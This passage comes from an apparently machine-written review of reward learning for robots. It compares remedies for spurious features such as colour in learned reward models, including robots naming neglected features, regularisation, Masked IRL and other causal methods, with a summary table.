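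Twelve people then taught a real arm to carry a mug under three conditions: the robot asked for demonstrations without guidance, first performed the task as it had learned it, or named the neglected feature. In each condition, people gave three demonstrations for each of two tasks. The researchers told them all four objectives beforehand, and the robot always named the right feature.

On a scale normalised by the range of true rewards, the learned reward improved by 0.021 when the robot named the feature. It got worse by 0.018 without guidance and by 0.016 after the robot's performance (p < 0.001 for both differences). But when the robot had named a feature, the software also weighted the new demonstrations differently, on the assumption that people had attended mainly to that feature. Without this weighting, the reward got worse by 0.017 in that condition too. When the weighting was used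 in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant.

So most of the measured gain came from knowing which feature each demonstration was about, and a feature tag from the person would provide the same information. Naming the feature did change what people attended to, and after watching the robot perform, they often misjudged which feature it had neglected. But naming the feature didn't significantly reduce their workload, and only five of the twelve people preferred it, the same number as preferred watching the robot first.

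The study never asked people to explain themselves, so it can't show which direction of explanation works better. Merker and colleagues suggest combining the two in future work, with the robot first asking whether the feature matters. If the person said no, they would have to give three fewer demonstrations.

### Constraining the reward model

Regularisation requires no extra input from anyone, but it uses no information about which feature is the distractor. A penalty on the sum of squared weights is 16 for either a reward for size, (4, 0), or a reward for redness, (0, 4), but only 8 for the mixture (2, 2), which fits the ordinary pairs equally well. The penalty therefore favours a reward that is half redness. In the vehicle study by Nayak and colleagues, regularisation did about as well as tags, but none of the tests broke a correlation present in training.

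*FLoRA* (2025) adapts an existing reward model to a small number of new preferences by changing relatively few parameters. This limits overfitting and preserves what the model has already learned. It would help with redness only if the original model's rewards did not depend on colour.

Other methods try to separate the causal features inside the model. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* splits the features the model extracts from a text into causal and non-causal factors, and *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) trains the reward only on internal variables that it identifies as free of bias. Both papers deal with language models, not robot trajectories. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar think such changes to a model's architecture have inherent limits.

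*Masked IRL* learns from demonstrations and instructions. It applies a causal constraint to robot trajectories by adding a penalty if the reward changes when an irrelevant part of the scene changes. The penalty depends on GPT-4o's list of relevant parts. With clear instructions, GPT-4o missed none of the relevant parts, but about a fifth of those it listed were irrelevant. When instructions left out the object or what to do about it, GPT-4o missed 9% of the relevant parts, and nearly half of those it listed were irrelevant.

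Deleting everything that GPT-4o left off its list worked poorly, probably because the reward model could never recover a relevant part that the list had missed. A model that received the instruction only as an extra input needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations as the penalised model to do equally well. The instruction is better seen as a low-effort form of explanation than as an alternative to it, because one sentence covers many demonstrations.

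### Under the same budget

None of these studies compared its remedy with human explanations using the same amount of evaluators' time for each. The table shows what information about the distractor each remedy requires and how an evaluator's reason could help.

| Remedy | Must somebody know the distractor in advance? | How a reason could help |
|---|---|---|
| Colour-swapped pairs | Yes | It suggests which features to swap |
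| Two paths in one scene (CHOP) | No, if the distractor is in the background | It separates features of the paths |
| Redesigned scenes (CRED) | No, but the list of features must include it | It replaces a comparison when no scene separates the rewards |
| Ranked recordings (IMPEC) | No, but some recordings must break the pattern | It separates rewards that agree on every recording |
| Altered trajectories (PRIMT) | No, but the language model must guess the cause | It replaces the guess |
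| Re-rendered frames | No, but the instruction must name everything that matters | It adds objects that the instruction left out |
| The robot names a feature | No, but the list must include the neglected feature | It shows whether the feature matters |
| Regularisation | No | It shows which weights to penalise |
| Penalties based on an instruction (Masked IRL) | No, but the instruction must make clear what matters | It corrects the list of relevant features |

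The cube tests of Hwang and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison between varied data and reasons. Their shared model without reasons learned from tasks with opposite colour patterns, but with images it still did much worse than ReCouPLe. However, colour still predicted the answer within each task. A stronger baseline without reasons would be trained on both patterns in the same task, for example with the colours swapped in 50 of the 500 image comparisons for Pick. If that model matched ReCouPLe, the reasons would have been unnecessary in this test.
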